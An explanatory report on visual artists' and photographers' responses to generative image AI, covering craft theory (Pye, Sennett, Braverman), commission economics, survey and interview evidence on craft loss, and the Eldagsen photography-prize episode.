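# How visual artists and the public have responded to generative AI, and the sense of craft loss

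## Image generators, commissioned work and the meaning of craft

Image generators produce new pictures from a written description, called a prompt, or from a reference picture. They reached the general public in 2022, and illustrators, photographers, designers and concept artists (who draw the characters and places of a film or game before anyone builds them) have argued about them ever since. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 verified professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) and found that most strongly opposed using generative AI. Some objections concern money, and others concern developers' use of artists' pictures without permission. Practitioners also say that a skill they spent years acquiring is disappearing or no longer counts. This complaint, called craft loss, is harder to measure, and understanding it requires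 some knowledge of how the software works, what clients pay artists for, and what people have meant by craft.

### How a generator makes a picture

Developers train image generators on captioned pictures, usually hundreds of millions or more. In the most common design, called diffusion, a program adds random speckle, or noise, to each picture. A neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates which part is noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the settings to make the next estimate more accurate. After enough rounds, the network can remove noise from pictures that were not in the training set, and the caption guides the result.

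To make something new, the software begins with pure noise and repeats the cleaning step, often a few dozen times, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield as many versions as the user wants. Many systems work on a compressed form of the image, in what engineers call latent space, and expand the result at the end. Lebakeng (2026) points out in *The medium is the mimicry* that this process synthesizes a picture rather than fetching or assembling existing artworks. Some newer products build the picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, but they too learn from captioned pictures.

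Artists had made images with software for decades before 2022. Harold Cohen wrote a drawing program, Aaron, and Vera Molnár used automatic procedures to vary geometric shapes. The image generators of 2022 needed only a sentence of ordinary language. According to *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), the companies behind DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion marketed them explicitly to artists, and a backlash followed when it emerged that the training data included copyrighted work. *Cosmopolitan* ran a generated cover in 2022 and said it "only took 20 seconds to make". That can only be the machine's running time, since somebody had to word the prompt and choose the picture.

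Four years later, speed is no longer much of a novelty. Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite makes an image in about four seconds, according to Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), dated 4 November, puts output at 4 billion images a week across the company's products. The editing controls in the OpenAI announcement probably matter more to working artists, because they now keep characters, products and brand details consistent from one revision to the next. A picture book needs the same child on every page and an advertising campaign needs the same bottle in every shot, so a tool that could not manage this was of limited use for either.

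### What clients pay for

Illustrators typically work on commission, drawing something to meet a need the client describes. Illustration Knowhow's *Pricing* (2021) explains that clients are buying a licence to reproduce the work. The fee is therefore mostly for that licence rather than for the labour of drawing, and an hourly rate is of little use in negotiating. Under the usual flat fee, the illustrator keeps the copyright and grants only the uses named in the brief.

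The price then depends on how the client will use the picture. *Guide to copyright and licensing*, by the illustration agency Folio Art, contrasts a poster for a one-night event with a six-month campaign of billboards, subway posters and online adverts across North America. A client who also wants to stop the artist from licensing the picture to anyone else pays more, because the artist gives up future income. For books, the illustrator may receive royalties, a share of sales, though educational publishers commonly offer a lump sum instead. If the illustrator signs over the copyright, the Australian Society of Authors' *Book Illustrations* recommends adding 20 percent to the fee.

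Photographers also live on commissions and licences, and many place pictures in stock libraries, which license existing images. Concept artists are more likely to sell their time, working inside a studio on a salary or a contract. They may own none of what they draw. UniSA Library, at the University of South Australia, warns creators that many organisations' conditions of employment give the company all the intellectual property that staff produce. These categories often overlap, and Arts Professional's *Visual artist earnings down 40% on 2010* reports that about half of British visual artists top up their income with other work.

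This way of paying explains how an adequate picture can displace a commission. A client such as a small café or trade newsletter wants a serviceable image for a limited use, at a price in proportion to that use. Stock libraries have long competed for such clients. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American design association, describes stock as an option for designers when a unique commission is not possible. It says that clients who license directly from the illustrator have more assurance of quality and of not seeing the same picture everywhere. A generator can make a picture for the particular client, which a stock library cannot, while keeping the low price and speed of stock. The result only has to be close enough to an illustrator's work that the client will not pay the difference, and clients accept a less close match when the use is smaller.

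The reasoning is weaker at the expensive end of the market, where a company planning a continental campaign has reasons to want exclusivity, clear legal title and a named person who will answer for the work. Cheap, short-lived jobs would probably disappear first. Beginners may well learn on those jobs, and if so, a loss of income at the bottom of the trade would lead to a loss of skill some years later.

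### Pye and Sennett on craft

David Pye, an English furniture designer and teacher, gave craft a precise meaning in *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968) by distinguishing the workmanship of risk from the workmanship of certainty. In the workmanship of risk, quality "depends on the judgment, dexterity and care which the maker exercises" (reprinted in Rowden's *The Art of Workmanship*). Pye meant risk to the object, not to the maker. In the workmanship of certainty, jigs, guides or machinery fix the quality before the maker has finished a single saleable item.

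Pye's chief example, as Klein recounts it in *The Risk is to the Object Itself*, compares writing with a pen to using a printing press. A person writing by hand can spoil any letter, including the last. A press can jam, but not because the printer lacks dexterity, and the shape of the letters no longer depends on anyone's hand. Pye placed the typewriter in between, because a typist can spoil the page in countless ways but an N will never look like a U. The test is whether the result is "predetermined and unalterable once production begins". Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* quotes this phrase along with Pye's remark that pure risk has hardly ever existed, because makers have used templates and jigs since ancient times. The difference is therefore one of degree, and an illustrator with a tablet, an undo command and stored brushes already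 runs less risk than a watercolourist.

Image generators fit Pye's scheme badly. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the result is not predetermined, and in that respect the process resembles the workmanship of risk. But the variation comes from the starting noise, not from the user's dexterity. The user exercises care and judgement in wording the prompt and choosing among the results. Pye's definition doesn't settle whether that is enough to call the activity craft, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

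The American sociologist Richard Sennett was more interested than Pye in why people do skilled work. In *The Craftsman*, Sennett (2008) defines craftsmanship as "the desire to do a job well for its own sake", and counts doctors, computer programmers and artists among those who can have it. On this view, a painter who hurries out hack work may have less of it than a conscientious lab technician. In *The Troubled Craftsman*, an extract from the same book, Sennett (2017) names two emotional rewards of skill: it anchors people in tangible reality, and it lets them take pride in their work. Both take time, and he cites the common estimate of ten thousand hours to produce a master carpenter or musician. He adds that craftsmen take most pride in skills that mature, because slow practice makes the skill their own.

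Sennett made a related claim about machines well before text-to-image software existed. When architecture schools replaced hand drawing with computer-assisted design, a young architect at MIT objected that one comes to know a site by tracing and retracing it, and that the computer's regenerated version does not teach the same thing. Sennett agreed, but he calls computer-assisted design a necessary technology and objects to its misuse, when people let the machine do the learning and merely watch. People who quote him against computers tend to drop this qualification. Lebakeng extends the argument to image generators, reasoning that makers learn by coping with the resistance of their materials and that a prompt meets none. Lebakeng limits this claim to pictures made from words alone and allows that working from one's own images, with repeated correction by eye, may keep more of the old engagement.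 The argument is philosophical and includes no observation of artists at work, so it describes what might be lost without showing that it has been.

### Braverman and deskilling

Sennett explains what an artist might miss, and Harry Braverman, an American socialist and former metalworker, offers a reason why an employer would want to remove it. Reorganising work so that it no longer needs the worker's skill is usually called deskilling. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman traced deskilling to "the separation of conception from execution", which means separating decisions about what to make and how from the work of making it.

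Braverman's most detailed case was the machinist, who in the 1880s started from a drawing and decided how to cut the metal. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, counted twelve variables in the operation of turning alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the speed of the machine. Over twenty-six years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings, and from then on machinists had to follow instructions instead of using their own knowledge. Braverman thought the purpose was to "cheapen the worker by decreasing his training and enlarging his ...".

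Taylor began by collecting what workers already knew. A developer who trains a network on millions of artists' pictures does something comparable, without watching anyone draw. Taylor's system took planning away from machinists and left them the cutting. With an image generator, the client or art director can instead keep the idea and have software execute it. The illustrator, who used to supply much of both, may be left with correcting the output or with nothing. Most illustrators also don't have a manager in Braverman's sense. Freelancers can refuse to use a generator, but their clients can still use one.

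People who write about generators often suggest that the concept matters and the making does not. *Generative AI and Creative Work* analysed 188 online articles from 19 sources, along with 19 product descriptions, and found that they favoured concept over execution and quickly learned skills over those that take years. These texts mainly reflected the views of journalists and technology companies, so they are good evidence of how generators are publicised but no evidence of what studios have done.

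Braverman acknowledged in his own text that the process that makes work more menial also creates new crafts and specialties, which at first belong to the workers. Many readers reduce him to the thesis that capitalism steadily makes work more menial. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he insisted this was too simple. One task can therefore lose skill while another gains it, and a study that looks only at the old task will miss the new skill.

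### Four things that "loss" can mean

When artists say they have lost something to image generators, they may mean skill, income, professional identity or meaning. Loss of skill can mean that a person draws worse after two years of not drawing, or that they draw as well as ever but nobody hires them for it. Loss of income can mean fewer commissions, lower fees or a lost job. Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are through their occupation, together with other people's recognition of it. Sennett came close to this idea in an interview, Utne's *Crafting a New World*, where he described finishing an object as a way of saying "I made this. I exist." Meaning is the satisfaction and purpose that someone finds in the work itself, whether or not anyone else sees it.

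Losses of income, skill and meaning often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A salaried concept artist may keep the same job and pay but lose meaning, and perhaps skill, as repairing generated images replaces drawing. An illustrator may lose small clients and still love the work as much as before. An amateur with no fees to lose can still feel that years of practice have become faintly ridiculous.

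Each loss also needs its own evidence. Earnings records can show a fall in income. To show that people draw less well, a researcher would need samples of their drawing over time, and an artist's own report is a poor substitute. Identity and meaning can hardly be studied except by asking artists. Yet questionnaires tend to combine these losses. If an artist agrees that AI has harmed their career, the researcher learns very little about which losses they mean. Jiang and colleagues report added stress and reduced job opportunities among the effects of generative AI, but only reduced job opportunities clearly concern income, and stress could come from any of the four losses.

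### The kinds of study

Much of what the press reports about artists comes from surveys by professional associations, which usually question their own members and often do so in support of a campaign. These associations can reach a scattered, largely self-employed workforce that few others can. But people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. An illustrator who has just lost a client, for example, has more reason than most to fill in a survey about AI. Surveys limited to members also leave out artists who don't belong to the association.

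Some surveys are run by independent academics but recruit respondents through an artists' organisation. DACS, the society that manages British artists' rights and royalties, commissioned the research centre CREATe at the University of Glasgow to study artists' earnings independently. CREATe's *The Artists Earning Survey 2024* (2024) combines focus groups and interviews with a survey of DACS members, with 1,451 respondents in all. The University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* reports that median income has fallen since 2010 to £12,500, but twelve years of that period passed before image generators reached the public.

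Academic surveys usually screen respondents more carefully. Jiang and colleagues accepted only verified professionals, which excludes hobbyists and people who have a grudge but no portfolio. Verification doesn't prevent self-selection, though, because a professional may still answer out of anger. A single survey also can't show change, except through what respondents remember.

Interview studies cover few people but let them answer at length. Researchers commonly use thematic analysis on the transcripts, labelling passages and grouping the labels into recurring themes. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) interviewed 13 self-described novice artists for an hour each and grouped the labels into categories of difficulty. It looked at what help beginners needed in the early stages of a picture, a subject more likely to bring out wishes than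 grievances. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), which followed Chinese digital painters over time, is more relevant to the loss of craft. Its interview questions cover whether the painter is a freelancer, an employee or a studio founder, who the clients are, and at which stage AI is used, from first ideas and rough sketches to rendering and outright generation. The answers let researchers distinguish painters who use a generator to collect references from those whose employers want finished pictures from it. A survey would be needed to find out how many painters are in each group.

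## The case that skill, identity and meaning are being lost

Artists rarely set out craft loss as an argument. They mention it in interviews, in survey comments and in posts online, usually in a sentence or two that also touches on money or copyright. At their strongest, the remarks add up to something like this:

1. Part of a picture's worth lies in somebody having made it.
2. An artist's judgement forms through years of making pictures by hand.
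3. Other people recognise someone as an artist because they know that the person has done this work.
4. Generators supply pictures without the making, take away much of the practice, and leave other people unsure whether anybody did the work.
5. Therefore generators cost artists meaning, skill and professional identity.

None of these steps involves income, so the argument, if it works, should hold even for an artist whose earnings never fell. The claims about worth, judgement and recognition would have made sense to an illustrator in 1990. The claim about generators is new and harder to support, because it combines three changes that each need separate evidence.

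### Worth in the making

The photographer Daniel Arnold was one of ten people in the arts who answered three questions for Elephant's *What Artists Really Think of AI*. He doubts that anyone who has spent much time making things would deny that "it's the making part (not the things) that holds the value". He likens generators to karaoke and paint-by-number, and adds, "Art is making something, not having it." The ten are not a representative sample, since the magazine introduces them as people who find meaning in "the realness of it all".

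The illustrator Christoph Niemann made a more practical argument in The New York Times in 2025. "Automating the creation of art is like automating life," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in FlowingData's *Illustrated fears about AI generated art* (2025). He starts with a rough goal, runs into dead ends and gets stuck, and that is when new ideas come to him. A person who skips the drawing therefore skips the process that would have produced the idea. "I can't make art when I'm excluded from the most crucial moments," he says in *How Christoph Niemann Uses AI in His Work*.

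Arnold thinks the value of making belongs to the maker, and if so, a client has no reason to pay extra for it. Niemann thinks that making also changes the picture, which a client might care about. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom *Generative AI and Creative Work* quotes at length, explains how. He argues that art requires choices "at every scale", and that the countless small ones made during execution matter as much as the few large ones at the start. A short prompt contains few choices, so the software must supply the rest, either by averaging what other people have chosen or by imitating one of them. Chiang expects dull or derivative work in both cases. His example is a story, but the reasoning also applies to pictures.

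Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, came close to testing this. With the consent of four professional illustrators in New York, they adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to thirty pictures by each. They then interviewed the illustrators, who spent two to three hours generating pictures in their own styles. The artists recognised their colours, their shading and some of their textures, but only in fragments. One liked a texture but could not tell whether it was grass or rock, and she would have drawn the two differently. Another felt that "the actual act of drawing is not present".

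Yet the four artists tended to find the copies of one another's work more successful than the copies of their own. A trained colleague may miss a small choice that matters to its maker, and a marketing manager is even less likely to notice it. This weakens Chiang's point as a reason for clients to keep paying illustrators. It also helps explain the distress of the artists, who care about a difference that few buyers can see. The generator was already dated, and better software may have fixed the muddled grass.

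Niemann does use AI for some tasks. He had ChatGPT write a script to fill a page with circles of random sizes, and got several versions in minutes. He says the job would take days with older digital tools. He evidently thinks labour has worth only when he is deciding something. Chiang would reply that nobody can sort the work so neatly, because the artistry lies in how the small choices bear on the large ones. An artist who agrees with Chiang can hand over almost no tasks without loss.

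### Judgement and practice

Sennett held that slow practice makes a skill one's own, and illustrators talk about style in much the same way. One of the four New Yorkers told Porquet and colleagues that when a brief is unlike anything she has done before, she worries, dislikes her first sketches and has to expand what she knows. After this "pain of growth", she discovers something and her work changes. She said her model could not do this for her because it would need her new pictures first. On her account, style develops through difficulty, so artists who hand the difficult work to a model are unlikely to develop it.

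In *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.*, published in The New York Times in December 2025, the sociologists Petre and Ticona extend the point about established artists to beginners. They spent a year interviewing book authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists, as well as labour leaders, lawyers and technologists. They dispute a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the top performers, arguing that a median writer in their twenties may become a great one by their forties, given enough work. The routine jobs that AI stands to replace soonest are the ones on which people improve.

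Their example is Karla Ortiz, an illustrator, painter and concept artist from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico. Early in her career she supported herself by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. She says she could not have lived as an artist without such jobs, and that "a lot of folks today can't find" them because employers use AI instead.

Ortiz's account links the loss of beginners' jobs to the loss of skill, which makes income part of the case for craft loss. The evidence for this link is thin. An illustrator surveyed by Jiang and colleagues found it demoralising to see "a lot of younger artists giving up", and a participant in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) expected the next generation of creators to shrink as AI outpaces the development of human skill. Both were talking about other people. Confirming their fears would require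 following beginners for ten years or more, but generators have been public for only four years.

### Recognition

Ortiz described seeing a generator produce pictures in her style as "a gut punch". She was hurt that "they were using my reputation", along with work she had trained for all her life. A reputation depends on an audience connecting the work with the person, and artists report that this connection is failing in several ways.

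Buyers may stop rewarding artistic skill. For *Understanding Generative AI in Art*, Shi, Jain and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 artists, fifteen of them in China and the others in Japan, Korea, the United States and Canada. One manga artist said studios used to hire him because he was good at a certain style, but by 2023 they hired him because he could adapt quickly to many styles. "I am not saying I draw better now than before," he said, though he earned more. In an earlier pilot interview, another artist complained that collectors and galleries were so taken with the novelty of generated pieces that they overlooked effort and skill.

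Audiences may also stop believing that the artist did the work. In *The Impact Of Generative AI On Artists*, Kawakami and Venkatagiri (2024) used thematic analysis to study artists' social media posts. They found that the public increasingly distrusted artists, and that accusations of using AI led to stress and fear of unemployment. Because the posts already existed, an interviewer's questions could not influence them. But people who post are self-selected, as survey respondents are, and posts collected for a June 2024 conference cover only the early reaction. *Studying Artist Sentiments around AI-generated Artwork* (2023) combined public posts from Reddit, Twitter and ArtStation with seven interviews, and reported both fears of plagiarism and some creators' hopes for new uses of the tools. Artists have since begun to record themselves at work as proof in case someone accuses them.

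*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on popular rejection of AI, describes artists under pressure to use generators to survive commercially and under equal pressure to avoid them to keep their credibility. Artists who refuse to use generators may still face suspicion.

The way people write about generators probably makes this worse. *Generative AI and Creative Work* analysed 188 articles about art and AI, published from 2020 onwards and found through Google and Bing. It excluded academic papers, tutorials and outlets with five or fewer articles on the subject. Besides the preference for concepts and quickly learned skills, it found that writers favoured automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, and the finished artefact over the process. The clearest examples came from companies. Descript, which makes video-editing software, had the slogan "Let your creativity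 flow, and make AI do the rest".

A reader who accepted all this would see little value in a decade of life drawing. But the researchers studied what outlets published, not what readers came to believe, and their five-article rule favours outlets that cover AI regularly. Contempt for technical execution also existed before AI image generators. One commentator in the sample placed generated pictures in a postmodern tradition that values an artwork's theory above its skill. Anna Ridler, an artist who exhibits the thousands of images she assembled to train her own models, observed that people have long valued craft less than art because craft is repetitive and anonymous.

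### Clients and employers

So far the case has been about artists' beliefs about their work. It also depends on why artists who hold these beliefs can't simply ignore generators, and most of the testimony on that is about bosses and clients.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant gathered stories from visual artists, illustrators and graphic designers for a September 2025 article in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine. Its title says that artists are losing "work, wages, and hope", and the people in it describe how AI is used to lower their pay, degrade their work or replace them. In the opening, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope*, Merchant argues that corporate customers soon found AI output too unreliable for jobs that demand accuracy, and that creative work was the easiest for managers to automate. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of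 workers, and in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) he describes an old power struggle in which bosses use new machinery to deskill people. His evidence is good for showing what the loss is like and how it happens, but it can't show how common the loss is, because self-selection is bound to be strong in a newsletter with a standing section called "AI Killed My Job".

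A 19-minute film from the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a nonprofit at the University of Texas at Austin, includes a wider mix of people. It is based on the project's 2025 survey of American arts and design graduates. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026), one artist in the film recalls a client who asked her to recreate a generated picture in her own style. Another was told to "get over it" after voicing doubts about the technology. An editorial cartoonist who grew up under a dictatorship says that "AI has no history, it has no soul". Other interviewees call AI a tool, and Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* mentions an architect who uses it to turn drawings into 3D models. Creative Bloq notes that illustrators are the wariest, partly because of what they think art means. The director, Jan Oliver Lucks, chose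 whom to show, so the film is evidence of the range of opinion but not of how common each opinion is.

Shi and colleagues suggest that reluctant artists start using generators because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by taking a certain step whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off once all have taken it. An illustrator who uses a generator can offer more versions in less time. Rivals must do the same or lose work, and once they all have, nobody has an advantage, while each has put up with poor tools and handed over pictures to train them. Eighteen of the 25 said that they used generators mostly to avoid losing to their peers, and only two to produce better work. A digital designer lost a short contract when a colleague showed their employer hundreds of generated layouts. "I wish I had known how to do the same thing,"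 he said.

The theory depends on the number of commissions staying fixed. Shi and colleagues assert this, but 25 interviews cannot establish it, and seven of the artists they interviewed reported higher profits. They also recruited people who had used generators or felt their effects, so the figure of eighteen out of 25 is weak evidence about artists in general. Still, the dilemma shows how artists could give up practices that nearly all of them value, without any of them changing their mind.

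### Anyone can still draw

One objection is that generators don't stop anyone from making art by hand. The potter Shino Takeda, another of Elephant's ten, has never used AI in creative work and doesn't expect it to make pottery any better or more convenient. Arnold played with a generator for twenty minutes, dropped it, and says he doesn't care whether anyone else uses one. He is more certain than most that value lies in making, and he concludes that generators have taken nothing from him. His view is consistent, because if the value lies in making, he keeps it as long as he can still make things.

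Petre and Ticona would answer that Arnold's freedom requires money. More people have always wanted to paint and write than there were paying jobs, and those with independent wealth could afford to wait or work unpaid. A costume designer and illustrator who had seen employers bring in ChatGPT told Jiang and colleagues about plans to do a doctorate outside the arts. This person will still be able to draw in the evenings, but professional skill seems to require drawing all day on a stream of unfamiliar problems.

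The reply defends the claim about skill but weakens the rest of the case. Petre and Ticona themselves conclude that AI endangers people's ability to make a living from creative work, not creativity itself. On that view, much of what artists call craft loss is a loss of income with slow consequences, and restoring the income would restore most of the craft. For amateurs, who had no income to lose, the objection about skill largely succeeds.

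### Commercial illustration was never free expression

Someone could also object that illustrators are mourning a freedom they did not have. Porquet and colleagues list three ways studios took control of illustrators' styles long before image generators existed. Designers collect other people's pictures into moodboards to show clients the look they have in mind, often without recording who made them. Studios save money by having employees draw in a freelancer's style. Work-for-hire contracts give the client the copyright and can bar the artist from showing the picture in a portfolio. One of the four illustrators said that many of her colleagues "really just draw what was being asked of them".

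All of this can be true without weakening the argument, because craft does not require freedom. Pye's definition concerns the maker's judgement, dexterity and care, and a carpenter who builds a staircase to somebody else's plan exercises all three. Constraint may even help. The illustrator who spoke of the pain of growth was describing client briefs that make her uncomfortable, and without them she might have gone on drawing what she already knew.

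An ordinary brief names a subject and a use, and leaves the pose, the light and the composition to the illustrator. A client who sends a generated picture to copy has already decided nearly everything. A 3D artist surveyed by Jiang and colleagues avoids image generators but has had to "springboard off" such pictures from clients. This is Braverman's separation of conception from execution, though he might not have expected the illustrator to still do the handwork after losing most of the decisions.

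Artists who set their own terms seem to fare better. Isosävi (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Artistic Practice*, interviewed five Finnish contemporary artists, all of whom used AI. They described their role as moving towards curating and guiding the software, said that they kept control and authorship, and expected human intention and physical craftsmanship to hold their value. Five willing users can't represent a profession, but the contrast suggests that an artist's control over the work may matter as much as the software, which gives the objection some force. If studios had already been taking decisions away from illustrators for years, generators have sped up a loss that they did not start. Shi and colleagues make a related criticism, calling part of the opposition misled because many artists blame the technology and overlook the companies that own and profit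 from it.

### The grief is over status

The least flattering explanation for artists' sense of loss is that they miss being special. Picsart's chief executive, in one of the articles the media researchers collected, says that things which took years to learn are now quicker and easier, so more people can be creative. If so, trained artists have lost a monopoly, and they talk about soul and meaning as people with a monopoly usually do. Some of the testimony invites this reading. The illustrator Sara Rabin told Elephant that AI is "a tool for the weak". In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, a Chinese digital painter said "I have no meaning anymore" because AI can do everything, a reason that concerns competition rather than the pleasure of painting.

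Rabin, however, expects people who can still make a picture to become "rare and coveted" once the hype fades. Anyone who thinks generators will raise the standing of skilled artists but still objects to them must have another reason. Porquet and colleagues found one while recruiting illustrators. Of the seven they approached, three refused, one from lack of interest and two because it would be too confronting to watch a machine easily reproduce their life's work. Nobody's public standing was at risk, since no client would have seen the results and the researchers kept the models on a password-protected device. The two illustrators feared what they themselves would think of their work afterwards. All four who took part said they were not worried about being replaced, but the most worried had already declined.

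People who believe craft is being lost can accept that recognition is a kind of status. Wanting credit for one's work is different from wanting others to be unable to do it. The objection that artists are defending their status is sound when they complain only that strangers can now make pictures too, because a stranger's picture doesn't reduce anyone's skill. Even so, *Generative AI and Creative Work* warns that if employers stop valuing technical skill, art training is likely to decline, and only people who can afford it without a job at the end will still get it. The paper gives no figures on training.

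## What photographers say is at stake

Photographers share many of the illustrators' grievances, but their central complaint differs because, unlike illustrators, they make almost none of an image by hand. They see their contribution as finding the place, judging the light, pressing the shutter at the right moment and coming back with a record of something that happened. "I am a witness. I am present when and where life unfolds," says Aleksander Nordahl, who photographs pollution in Norway's coastal waters, in Tom's Guide's *‘Sell authenticity and don’t rely on AI-driven shortcuts’*.

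A generated drawing is still a drawing, but a generated picture that looks like a photograph seems to record an event that never took place. The complaint is therefore strongest where people use the picture as a record. It is much weaker for catalogue photographs of kettles on white paper, and many working photographers' jobs are more like that than like Nordahl's work.

### A trade already in difficulty

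Photographers' troubles began well before 2022. For *The impact of disruptive innovation on creative workers*, Williams, McDonald and Mayes (2021) interviewed professional photographers in depth about digital media and crowdsourcing platforms, which match clients with freelancers for single jobs. They found that both had profoundly changed the labour market, the value people placed on photographers' services, and photographers' professional identity.

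The same Queensland researchers surveyed 51 photographers about the platforms. According to Australian Photography's *New research finds many photographers believe digital platforms are damaging the industry*, 55 percent had deliberately stayed away, and another 20 percent had left, mostly because no work came. Some thought a platform job was unlikely to earn enough to justify the time and expense. They also wanted a creative reputation and repeat clients, and a platform selling single jobs does little to help with either.

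Photographers' professional identity was also uncertain before generative AI. Yvan Cohen used to answer "I'm a photographer" without hesitating when asked what he did, but in *A Photographer's Identity Crisis in the Digital Era* (Cohen, 2020) he asked who or what a photographer is. He attributed his old confidence partly to equipment so costly and complicated that only a small group, mainly white men, could use it. He partly missed that exclusivity, so the objection that artists are mourning their status fits him better than it fits most illustrators. Commercial photographers had another worry. In *Otherwise you're just the button pusher*, Harper (2016) noted that they commonly consider creativity central to their work, while scholars seldom credit them with creative freedom.

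This history makes what photographers now say about generators harder to interpret. Someone whose fees fell in 2015 and again in 2024 may blame AI for both declines, and a questionnaire that covers only AI will not separate the two causes.

### Eldagsen's refusal

Boris Eldagsen, a Berlin artist, had been taking photographs for about thirty years when he turned to image generators in 2022. In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), he explains that his commercial jobs had vanished after the pandemic and that he thought himself too old for advertising. That autumn, when he would normally have been out with a camera, he was in hospital waiting rooms with his partner, who had cancer, and he could generate pictures there on his phone.

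In December 2022 Boris Eldagsen entered *The Electrician* in the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition. It looks like a black-and-white portrait from the 1940s, with an older woman half hidden behind a younger one. He had made it with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in about twenty stages. The rules allowed any device, and he didn't mention AI. *The Electrician* won, and he told Foster (2023), in *Boris Eldagsen*, that he had entered real photographs in competitions several times and never reached a shortlist.

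At the London ceremony on 13 April 2023, he walked on stage uninvited and turned the prize down. "AI is not photography," he said, and he asked how many in the audience had known or suspected that the image was AI-generated. He said he had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images.

The dates don't quite support the common retelling of this episode as a hoax that fooled the experts. Eldagsen (2023) sets out the correspondence in *Sony World Photography Awards 2023*. The organisers told him on 2 March that he had won. The next day he wrote to them about his work with generators and proposed a panel discussion, and they replied that he could keep the award. On 14 March they announced the winners without mentioning AI. The organisers told Seymour (2023), in *The camera never lies?*, that the judges had known and chose the picture anyway, and they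 accused Eldagsen of "deliberate attempts at misleading us". The two sides disagree about what the judges knew, but they agree that the organisers knew before the public did. Foster adds that a single person judged the whole open competition. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether experts can recognise a generated picture, and better evidence that a leading competition had not decided what its purpose was.

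Eldagsen wanted AI-generated images to have their own competitions and their own name. He adopted the word "promptography", which he credits to a Peruvian photographer. He told the BBC, "Photography is done with light," meaning that a digital photograph starts with light reflected from an object, even if much of the editing uses AI. He is an unusual figurehead for photographers who feel robbed, since he makes AI-generated pictures himself and teaches others to do so.

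The Spanish artist Joan Fontcuberta disputes the need for a separate word for generated pictures. In a book published in March 2026, he calls them "algorithmic photography" because the models learned from billions of photographs, and he points out that nobody needed a new noun when digital cameras replaced film. Eldagsen replied in an article with Miles Astray, who had reversed Eldagsen's trick in 2024 by entering a real photograph of a flamingo in a contest's AI category. It won, and the organisers disqualified it. In the article (Eldagsen and Astray, 2026), Eldagsen objects that by Fontcuberta's reasoning a photorealistic painting would be "Acrylic Photography". He says a model inherits the look of photographs without the physical link between light, a real event and a sensor.

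Eldagsen also concedes that photographs and AI-generated images can look identical, so he thinks trust has to rest on who made an image, how, and under what accountability. Gregory Chatonsky, in a reply printed with the article, goes further and holds that no image ever guaranteed authenticity and that institutions never had the power to control the flood of images. Chatonsky may be right about images in general, but a newspaper only needs to trust the photographer it sent. Eldagsen's position therefore leaves photojournalists with a strong claim to trust, but it offers almost nothing to advertising photographers, whose clients rarely ask whether the scene was real.

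The affair also prompted *AI is not photography*, an Oxford Internet Institute project that ran from April 2024 to December 2025 and set out to examine how far AI was intruding on photographers' professional legitimacy. The researchers planned to observe a new category called "virtual photography" on the picture-sharing site Flickr, analyse the images uploaded to it, and survey professional photographers about AI in shooting and editing. The project's page lists no findings.

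### Being there

*Generative AI in Documentary Photography* (Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui, 2025) has the fullest interviews. The researchers spoke for about an hour each with six established practitioners in the United States, most of them documentary photographers and one a visual editor with nearly fifty years' experience. None had used an image generator. They based part of each interview on Exhibit A-i, a project that used AI to illustrate the testimony of refugees from Australia's offshore detention centres, where nobody could photograph conditions at the time. The researchers then did a thematic analysis of the transcripts.

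All six had enough money to spend long periods on work they cared about. This makes them a poor sample of the trade. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that most respondents to one association's survey say AI has cost them jobs. But the six are useful to hear from because fear for their income can't explain much of what they said.

Some of their objections were about quality. One said that a photographer reacting quickly to somebody's emotion sometimes gets a "mistake that makes the photography feel different". The generated pictures also had mistakes, such as odd lighting and wrong proportions, but those only made them look fake. One generated picture illustrated the words of a refugee who had waited all day at a police station to report a beating. It showed an officer and another person, and the visual editor called it "purely literal", with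 no sense of the waiting. He said you don't need a photograph that shows you no more than its description does. Newer software has probably corrected the proportions, and it may manage a convincing look of exhaustion.

Other objections would remain even if the images improved. One photographer wanted to believe the testimony but found that the pictures made him doubt it. Another feared that readers who rejected the images would reject the interviews too, and that the refugees would have suffered for nothing. She recalled the altered picture of the pyramids that *National Geographic* once put on its cover, which people still bring up: "you do it once, and it's forever". A more convincing fake would only delay this damage until someone exposed it. The first photographer also said that with a manipulated picture "it's my name on the line", and he was unwilling to trust a computer with his reputation.

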